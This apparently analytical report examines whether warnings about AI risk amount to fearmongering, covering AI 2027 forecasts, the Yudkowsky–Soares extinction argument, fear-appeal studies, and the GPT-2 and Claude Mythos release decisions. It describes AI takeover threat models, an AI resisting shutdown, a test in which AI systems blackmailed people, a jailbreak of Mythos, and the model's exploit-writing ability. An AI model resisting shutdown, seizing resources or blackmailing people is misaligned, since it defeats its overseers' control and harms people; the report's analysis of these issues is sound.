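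Evidence from late 2026 supports a good deal of this. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google found in their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the projections for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon, which Naam's figures put at about 12 minutes, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also considered the objection that some real tasks are impossible, which could explain part of the gap. If nobody could complete a fifth of the requests in some group, no model could score above 80% on that group. But it is harder to explain in this way why the gap grew between June and October.

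METR's newest tests point in a similar direction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the evidence on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Kapoor said he was not surprised. According to OpenAI's September report, people there still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

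AI 2027 was also more accurate about technology than about society. Its technology predictions came fairly close, with progress at 70–90% of the forecast pace by August. But it wrongly predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the AI 2027 project called its forecast of how much the public would care about AI its "biggest predictive error".

Other evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well. The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years. That is fast adoption for any product, although customers can spend heavily on a tool long before it changes how they work. A more serious problem for their argument is that the loop in AI 2027 takes place inside AI companies, where most of the usual obstacles to adoption are missing. An AI laboratory doesn't need a regulator's approval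 or a new building to hand its programming to its own model, and its staff already know how to use it. OpenAI's researchers now run coding agents all day, often several at once. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly right, AI's effects are growing nearly as fast as its capabilities in the one industry that uses AI to build AI.

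## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies": whether fear persuades

*AI 2027* gave dates with wide ranges around them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares spend little time on when superintelligence might arrive, as Lawfare noted, but they have almost no doubt that it would kill everyone. The book came out on 16 September 2025 and was on the New York Times best-seller list by early October. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and Soares is its president.

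*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a good case for asking whether frightening people works. "Works" can mean changing what people believe about a danger, which policies they support, or what they do. Someone may accept that AI could kill everyone but still oppose a ban on it and never write to a politician. Most studies measure beliefs because those are the easiest to measure.

### From training to extinction

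MIRI's *The Problem* sets out much the same argument as the book in a shorter form. It has five main steps.

1. AI will not stop at human ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computer chips is easier than evolving a larger brain.
2. Nobody writes a modern AI's goals into it. Developers run a training process that adjusts a network until it scores well, and they cannot read the goals of the network that results.
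3. Those goals will probably differ from the ones the developers wanted. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people came to want sweet food and sex for their own sake, and then invented sweeteners and contraception.
4. More resources and less interference help with almost any goal. A superintelligence would therefore take what people need to live and stop them from switching it off, without hating anyone.
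5. People would get only one attempt. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one. Bill Joy made the same point about self-replicating machines.

The middle part of the book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Sable spreads what seems to be a mild cold but causes cancer a month later, and it gains power because people need its help to find cures.

Yudkowsky and Soares want the major powers to ban further AI progress by treaty. Under the treaty, nobody could own more than eight of 2024's most powerful chips without international monitoring, and as a last resort members would bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply.

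MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. The full version of the claim, which Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* quotes, also limits it to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", a condition that the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out.

### The case for bluntness

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI rejected advice to be more diplomatic and gave three reasons. Many other groups already offered a milder message, although some of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. MIRI also argued that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message could move governments to do something as drastic as halting AI development.

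Honesty is also a reason to state alarming beliefs plainly. Someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely but tells the public that AI "carries some risks" gives a false impression of their own view, and such understatement can mislead as much as exaggeration. But a candid speaker can still be fearmongering, because their belief may go beyond the evidence.

Soares claims that bluntness also works better. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls a dinner at which he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

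Soares's other evidence is the praise his book received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not endorse it in public. This suggests that a blunt message can persuade people, or at least draw polite praise, without leading them to act.

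Soares also disagreed with a friend about why California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill was already too weak to be believable, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He admitted that the veto fit both explanations.

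Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, observed in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that moderates and MIRI each say what they honestly believe, and that each also thinks its own message is better public relations. That coincidence is a good reason to look for evidence from people with no message of their own.

### Objections to the certainty and the title

Many of the book's critics also worry about AI. One of them, Clara Collier, objects that the authors' certainty depends on a "fast takeoff", a rapid jump from AI less able than people to AI far beyond them. In *More Was Possible*, she complains that they give this idea two sentences in the introduction and never defend it. If AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from their mistakes on weaker systems, and the fifth step no longer follows.

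Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. His colleague Rob Bensinger made the same case in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comparing slower progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. The comparison assumes that researchers could not make good use of the extra time, which Collier disputes. Since she wrote, METR has estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which makes rapid progress more plausible. But even at that speed, researchers still have a series of weaker models to study.

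Collier also points out that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in the 2000s, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. The technology has since changed completely. The argument may be general enough to cover both kinds of AI, but then the book's chapter on how developers train today's models adds less support than it seems to.

A reader who commented on MIRI's strategy complained that MIRI rarely predicts anything about the years before the catastrophe. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth, by contrast, can say where it will appear in the sky next month, and others can check. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book mostly offers parables instead of the evidence its title leads readers to expect. Mechanize is an AI company, so it has a stake in the debate, but its description of the book is fair.

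Yudkowsky's record gives some reason for doubt. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That is one badly failed forecast, though Shariatmadari adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* goes further and treats the truth of the book's claim as the only question that matters.

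Several sympathetic readers would change the title's wording. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a very favourable *Book Review*, would add "probably" before "dies". Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%. The philosopher William MacAskill, replying to Bensinger, said a chance of 1% to 40% was high enough to justify trying almost everything that might help. Another participant in that exchange thought much weaker claims than the title's would be enough to decide what to do.

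The cost-loss rule supports this last point, and *The statement IABIED is true* uses similar reasoning to defend the book's demands without near-certainty. But the probability still affects which precautions make sense. If extinction is 95% likely under any milder policy, milder policies are nearly useless and only a ban would be enough. If it is 10% likely, better testing and slower development might remove much of the danger while sacrificing far less. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need their high estimate to justify a ban over milder policies.

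Yudkowsky and Soares set out their reasoning for anyone to examine, and nobody has accused them of secretly believing something milder. But the evidence in the book supports serious concern much better than near-certainty. By this report's definition, the title is fearmongering, even though they believe it.

### When fear leads to action

The standard account of how people respond to frightening messages is the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed in 1992. People first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If the threat seems small, they lose interest. If it seems large, they judge what Witte called efficacy, which is whether anything would prevent the threat and whether they could do that themselves.

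| | They think they can do something | They think they can do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The threat seems large | They act against the danger | They act against their own fear, by avoiding the subject, denying it or distrusting the speaker |
| The threat seems small | They do little | They do little |

Suppose a leaflet tells homeowners that radon, a radioactive gas that seeps up from the ground, causes lung cancer. If it also explains that a cheap kit will detect the gas and a fan will remove it, many will buy the kit. If it only describes the cancer, the model predicts that some will throw the leaflet away and try not to think about radon.

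*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the largest possible threat and a remedy that requires the agreement of the world's major powers. It asks ordinary readers to talk to people they know, protest and vote. They can do all of these things, but few will feel that their vote could bring about that agreement. The model therefore predicts that many will turn away from the subject. MacAskill feared this reaction, writing that people might conclude "we're doomed" and that working on the problem was pointless.

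Research on other dangers supports only part of the model. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. It covered 248 groups from 127 articles, with more than 27,000 participants, and compared people who had received a fear appeal with those who had received a milder message or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the fear-appeal group would score higher than one from the other group about 58% of the time.

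Fear appeals worked better when they told people that they could do what the message recommended and that it would help. They also worked better for things people do once, such as having a medical test, than for habits they have to keep up. Both findings agree with Witte. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, even when the message gave no such reassurance. The common claim that frightening people makes them do the opposite of what they're told therefore has weak support. However, most of the messages were about health, where the person who acts usually gets the benefit, whereas nobody can protect only themselves from superintelligence.

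Climate change is a closer comparison, since it also needs collective action. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues reported an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They compared each of 11 short interventions with a control group on four outcomes. One intervention was a set of gloomy facts about the damage from climate change.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Increase |
|---|---|---|
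| Belief in climate change | Making the problem feel closer to home | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information online | Gloomy facts | 12.1% |
| Effort to plant trees | None | None |

Participants could plant trees by searching pages of numbers for particular ones, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed. None of the 11 interventions made people do more of this, and several made them do less. The task was tedious, so it partly measured patience. Still, gloomy facts increased sharing the most, which takes only a click, but did not increase effort on the tree task. A campaigner who judges a frightening message by how far it spreads could easily overestimate what it achieves.

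### Fear, hope and vivid stories about AI

An Oxford master's dissertation tested messages of fear and hope about AI. The student divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article about catastrophic AI risk, and the fourth was a control group. One article described only the dangers, another stressed promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

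The frightening article had the largest effect on belief. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk of an AI catastrophe as "extremely high", the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. It might have had an even larger effect if readers had not found it less credible than the hopeful article.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one raised it most, apparently because its readers thought regulation would work, but the differences between the three were too small to rule out chance. People who felt more afraid tended to favour regulation more. The frightening article drew the most support for a six-month pause in AI development. So fear can build support for a policy, though believing that the policy would work seems to matter too.

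Readers of the frightening and the hopeful articles said they were slightly more likely than the control group to look for more information or talk about the risks, but nobody checked whether they did. Because the student wrote all the articles herself, they may have differed in more than mood. She also warned that she had tested too many things without firm predictions.

Another experiment tested vividness with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read a short story about one AI danger, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or chemical weapons, told either through a single victim or through statistics. Both versions made people more concerned, but the stories with a victim had a larger effect, and people found them more vivid.

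Johnson (2026), in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, found AI doom less visceral than nuclear war, perhaps because human extinction has no victims yet. A writer can invent victims, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in the story of Sable. The most compelling story in the experiment, about a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was also invented. A made-up example such as Sable's cancer-causing cold can help people understand an argument, but it isn't evidence that the argument is true or that such an event is likely.

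### An evening at Harvard

The closest thing to a test of the book's message was a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares summarised the book's case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180 attending, who completed the same survey before and after.

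The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of the 89 respondents, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The shift in the median makes the change look larger than it was, because the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

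People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow the counterarguments, such as the point that training AI on human writing might make it easier to give it human values, but ten people are far too few to show this.

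These results don't fit the idea that talk of extinction makes people avoid the subject, but anyone inclined to avoid it could have chosen not to attend. The people who came were already unusually worried compared with AI researchers, who gave a median of 5% when asked a similar question in 2023. The study had no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high number may feel some pressure to give one. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the study and the book.

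The survey provides less evidence about policy. The share of respondents who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% before the event to 96% afterwards, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. The survey had no questions about the treaty or the bombing of data centres, and people who accept that the danger is real may still reject those measures. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz discusses a commentator who in effect endorsed the first two parts of the book but thought the demands in the third were unreasonable. Kestin and Soares also did not measure whether anyone took action after the event.

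### Jobs and children, or extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people and that campaigns should begin with harms closer to home. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and a co-author works for the campaign agency Blue State. They know a good deal about persuasion, but they also sell or practise the kind of campaign they recommend.

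Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings about AI might not persuade people. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how fast a doubling quantity grows, and they find it hard to care about something unlike anything they have experienced. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved the public, but Trippenbach and colleagues point out that many viewers remembered bombed cities. They admit that nobody has tested whether these mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

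Their main evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed each person four at a time. People chose which message would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition, and which would make them least likely. After 15 rounds, messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall.

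This method is good at ranking messages, but it forces people to put one last even if all four would move them. It therefore cannot show that talk of extinction has no effect, let alone that it does harm. Wording also affected the results, since one unpopular message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the average for mental health. And the survey recorded what people expected to do rather than what they did. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about their jobs seldom connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

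Trippenbach and colleagues plausibly suggest that public concern about smaller harms could help protect against larger ones. Public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for instance, could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which might also help against a catastrophe. They concede that it could just as easily lead only to age limits on chatbots.

MIRI objects that this approach would leave people with a false picture of the main danger. Suppose a campaigner fears extinction above all but talks only about children and chatbots, because that message tested well. Even if everything the campaigner says is true, parents who win an age limit will reasonably think the problem is solved, and they may feel deceived if they later learn what worried the campaigner most. This is the reverse of the distraction hypothesis, because the present harm would draw attention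 from the distant one. MacAskill, who worries about the effects of the blunt message, agreed that those effects were no reason to mislead people about one's views.

The objection does not apply to everyone. Many people think that lost jobs or harm to children are the main danger, and they are being honest when they say so. Even someone who fears extinction can begin with a familiar harm and then explain the larger one. A speaker can also tell people what they can do without understating the danger, so honesty and efficacy are easier to combine than the two sides suggest.

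The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* attempts this combination by advising people to speak plainly about extinction, admit uncertainty, avoid scaremongering and suggest something useful, such as writing to a politician. It also recommends pointing to "real incidents", including AI systems blackmailing people. But the best-known victim, the engineer in Anthropic's test, was fictional, so concrete examples need checking as much as predictions of doom do.

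## Models called too dangerous to release: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

People have more reason to suspect a sales pitch when a company warns about its own product than when the warning comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who are selling a book but not an AI. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote text, for fear of misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at hacking. News reports said both companies had called their models "too dangerous" to release, although neither announcement used the phrase. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark helped write the 2019 announcement at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, so critics in 2026 were hearing from some of the same people.

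### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could carry on for several paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version.

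OpenAI called its decision about releasing GPT-2 an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months. It admitted that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text only about half the time even on familiar subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI gave no probability for any of the harms.

The next day, the Independent reported this uncertainty as OpenAI's firm judgment, under the headline *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). The Next Web blamed OpenAI as well as the press. OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, and about half of the email was about GPT-2, while the rest was about the ethics of publishing such models at all. Its staff later explained that they had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but could not be sure it was safe, and that they were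 worried about text generators in general. These claims are much weaker than the headline's, but journalists could easily miss the difference in an email that mixed the two subjects. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had early access while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model.

Some AI researchers thought OpenAI had taken a smart precaution by withholding GPT-2 and others called it a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that anyone could copy the model in a month with eighty rented graphics chips, for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight chips a month to train, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger.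 A foreign government that wanted to influence an election could easily pay this, but many of the people trying to stop it could not. But copying the model would take a couple of months, which others could use to prepare. Howard was sure that people would misuse such models but could not decide whether OpenAI should have released this one.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. Meanwhile, its staff watched online forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reports that they found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was doing it. The people talking about it understood little of the technology, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to media attention, so the headlines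 may have given people the idea of misusing the model.

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the version already public.

Few people could have misused the full model while OpenAI was holding it back, so the lack of known misuse proves little about how dangerous it was. As with the year 2000 bug, cases where nobody took the precaution are more useful. Students at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to show that they could, and the smaller versions of GPT-2 had been public for months. OpenAI saw no misuse of these either, though it admitted that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

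GPT-2 was therefore probably a false alarm, but one that did little harm, since the precaution delayed researchers by nine months. OpenAI had been open about its doubts, and Solaiman and colleagues later wrote that the threat from less skilled attackers was less immediate than they had thought. The headlines deserve the charge of fearmongering more than the announcement does. But OpenAI did most of its testing after it had raised the alarm, and the researcher Delip Rao, quoted by Gizmodo, thought it had not spent enough time proving the model was dangerous.

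People kept describing GPT-2 as too dangerous to release after the evidence had stopped supporting that description. When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, the Independent ran the headline *AI deemed ‘too dangerous to release’ makes it out into the world* (Griffin, 2019), which made a planned publication sound like an escape.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a more specific claim and published much more evidence for it. Its *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected other developers' models to have the same abilities before long, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It did not plan to offer the model to the public. Instead, eleven partners, including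 Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software, with up to $100 million in free use.

A hacker first has to find a vulnerability, which is a flaw like a window that doesn't lock. The hacker then has to develop an exploit, which is a way to use that flaw to crash a program or take control of a machine.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, described Anthropic's tests of the model's ability to find security flaws and exploit them. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a security flaw, and left it to work. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker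 crash a machine remotely. The largest improvement was in exploits. Anthropic's previous best model had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

The shorter announcement left out some qualifications. One of its three examples was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tools had run the flawed line of code five million times without detecting the problem. Carlini and colleagues added that the flaw was not critical and that an attacker would probably struggle to exploit it.

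News coverage used much the same words as in 2019. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* said the company called Mythos "too dangerous to release publicly" and compared the decision with GPT-2. The BBC podcast The Global Story's *Mythos* (2026) attributed the same judgment to Anthropic and asked whether the company was being responsible or making a "carefully calibrated publicity move". The paraphrase was more accurate this time, because Anthropic had said it was withholding the model until it had better safeguards.

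Experts were divided. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who suspected the claims were "overhyped" because nobody outside could evaluate the model. Peter Swire, who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that many of his colleagues thought Mythos was "pretty much what was expected". The UK's AI Security Institute did get early access, and found that the model succeeded at 73% of its expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could do before April 2025. But the simulated networks it attacked had very weak defences. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared attacking them to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

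*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research group Epoch AI on 11 June 2026, reviewed all the public evidence the group could find. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure skill at developing exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good based on results from an early version of Mythos Preview or on tests that were too easy to separate them.

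The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. The model's main practical advantage in finding flaws seems to be fewer false alarms, which saves people time.

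Anthropic's warning was therefore well supported on exploits, but the announcement opened with the number of flaws found, which was weaker evidence of a leap. The company's emphasis later changed. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks had concerned them most. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was not just "hype", and that making such abilities widely available would probably force companies to fix flaws much faster. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom critics had accused of alarmism, wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question.

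On 9 June Anthropic released two models of the same class, Claude Mythos 5 for approved organisations and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Requests to Fable 5 that suggest a user wants to do harm go to a weaker model. The release doesn't show that the April warning was false, because the public version had safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked and defenders had had two months to make repairs. Techdirt (2026) reported that the US government put export controls on both models within days, after Amazon told it about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards. Anthropic then shut off access. By October it was offering security professionals a newer version, Mythos 5.1.

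### Four versions of the charge that alarm sells

Critics who call such warnings self-serving do not all mean the same thing.

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the most modest claim. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the risks may be real but argues that warnings of extinction still advertise the product, "intentional or not", because a machine that could wipe out civilisation would surely be able to handle everyday tasks such as email. AI companies need investors to believe their technology is enormously powerful, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering selling shares to the public.

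Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, thinks the fear that AI will cause human extinction is based more on science fiction than on science. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he says companies that spread this fear can attract investors and attention, present themselves as the safe choice, and get governments to burden their competitors, including those who give their models away. He also describes people who begin with mild warnings, receive praise and gradually become more alarmist, which can happen without anyone lying.

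In October 2025, David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, responded to an essay by Jack Clark by accusing Anthropic of pursuing a strategy of "regulatory capture" based on fearmongering. Regulatory capture means getting the government to make rules that serve the companies it is supposed to control.

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism in which the writer accepts a company's claims about its product's power and presents them as dangers. He had in mind academics and journalists, who may spread a company's message this way even if they dislike the company intensely.

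| Critic | What the alarm achieves | Is it deliberate? | Is the danger exaggerated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serazio | Makes the product look powerful | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Ng | Brings money, attention and rules that burden rivals | Sometimes | Yes, for extinction |
| Sacks | Wins rules that favour Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Vinsel | Spreads the seller's claims | Usually not | Usually, because the abilities are |

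Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. Swire called the Mythos announcement "a PR success, if nothing else", which supports Serazio but not Sacks. The trade publication PRmoment similarly observed in *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk* that limited access can make a product feel more important. To support Sacks, we would need evidence of what Anthropic intended, such as internal plans, and of rules that helped it at its rivals' expense. Vinsel's term fits anyone who repeated Anthropic's figures without checking them, but it fits less well when critics have other evidence. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, for example, called for urgent government action but relied on independent tests as well as Anthropic's own.

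### Replies to the charge

The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book answers the charge under the heading *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. It argues that a company's motives are relevant to how far we should trust its executives but are little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. Ng partly agrees, writing that motives are hard to guess and that he prefers to argue about the merits of particular policies.

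The website also points out that people warned about AI before there were AI companies to profit from it, and that academics and politicians with nothing to sell are warning about it now. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies invented the danger. It does little to support a claim like the one about Mythos, because at first only Anthropic and the few organisations it had chosen could use the model.

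Executives don't use alarm everywhere, as they should if it were such good advertising. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. When he testified to Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity but not that threat, according to the same website. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, posting as So8res (2026), complains that Amodei changed the subject when a television interviewer asked him in September whether AI could kill everyone. Soares wants companies to sound more alarmed, which is the opposite of what Sacks wants.

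Warnings may also put customers off. Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular. In a passage Willison (2026) quotes, Amodei agreed that the public views AI negatively but denied that warnings from people like him were the main cause. He blamed a long-standing distrust of companies and governments, an answer in which he has an obvious interest. A message could frighten the public and attract investors at the same time, so AI's unpopularity does not refute Serazio.

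Regulation can also hurt the company that gives the warning. Two months after Anthropic said publicly that its models' hacking skills mattered to national security, the government treated two of those models rather like weapons. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, calls the company's position impossible. The episode is evidence against the idea that Anthropic can turn fear into whatever rules it likes, though the company may have tried and failed.

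### What a motive does to the weight of a warning

Bayes' rule, which describes how to change a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much a motive should matter. Let D mean that a product is dangerous and W that its maker warns us. Then

P(D given W) = P(W given D) × P(D) / P(W),

where P(W) counts warnings about dangerous and safe products alike.

Suppose we think, before any warning, that a product has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A careful firm would warn us 90% of the time if the product were dangerous and 30% of the time if it were not. A firm that profits from alarm would also warn us 90% of the time if the product were dangerous, but 80% of the time if it were not. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 such products.

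| | Careful firm | Firm that profits from alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 100 dangerous products | 90 | 90 |
| Warnings about the 900 safe products | 270 | 720 |
| All warnings | 360 | 810 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 25% | about 11% |

The careful firm's warning raises our estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to 25%. The other firm's warning raises it only to about 11%, so we learn almost nothing from it, but it doesn't lower the estimate below 10%. A motive to exaggerate can make a warning uninformative, but the warning is evidence of safety only if the firm is *less* likely to warn when the danger is real than when it isn't. People who conclude that AI must be harmless because its makers profit from fear are mistaking an uninformative warning for evidence of safety.

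A low weight may also be enough to justify acting. If the cost-loss rule puts the threshold at 2%, the original 10% was already far above it, as are 11% and 25%, so the argument about the firm's motives doesn't affect the decision.

Choosing between 30% and 80% is difficult. Sacks would presumably choose a high figure for Anthropic. Altman's testimony and Amodei's interview suggest a lower one, since a firm that would sound the alarm regardless of the facts would be unlikely to miss the chance to do so before Congress or on national television. But a company could also tell investors something different from what it tells politicians.

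If somebody without a stake also gives the same warning, and is as reliable as the careful firm, the chance rises from 11% to about 27%. This holds only if that person has looked at separate evidence. Ten commentators who have read the same press release add almost nothing to it, which is why criti-hype is a problem even when the critics are honest.

### Evidence that can replace trust

Outside testing does the most to reduce the need to trust a product's maker. If a test would find a serious problem in 90% of dangerous products and only 5% of safe ones, a positive result would raise the chance of danger from 11% to about 69%, whatever the maker's motives. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a test of this kind. The institute found "a step up" in a field that was already improving quickly, but it depended on Anthropic for access.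 Testers are more convincing when the company can't choose them and they can publish results that embarrass it.

Published methods let others check a claim later, even if they can't check it immediately. In April Carlini and colleagues could describe less than 1% of the flaws they had found, because nobody had fixed the rest and the details would have helped attackers. They admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify, so for some of the hidden flaws they published a hash, a short code calculated from a document describing the flaw. Changing even one word would change the code, so Anthropic cannot rewrite its findings afterwards without being detected. It promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. A hash proves only that the document existed in April, and readers still have to judge the flaw when they see it. Professional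 security contractors had already provided some useful evidence, although Anthropic was paying them. They had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its rating of the flaw's severity in 89% of them.

Giving up money to issue a warning is also evidence that the speaker believes it, because a firm that only wants publicity will prefer a warning that costs it nothing. Anthropic gave up sales by not offering Mythos Preview to everyone. Its $100 million in free use was a smaller sacrifice than it looks, because Anthropic paid only for the computing, and the offer introduced some of the world's largest companies to a model they would later have to pay for. OpenAI gave up less in 2019, when it had no plan to sell GPT-2, and it ended its announcement by telling readers that it was hiring. The sacrifice is more obvious when an employee gives up shares in order to speak, as Jacob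 Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September 2026. This is good evidence that a person believes the warning, but not that the warning is true.

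## The International AI Safety Report: stating uncertainty to the public

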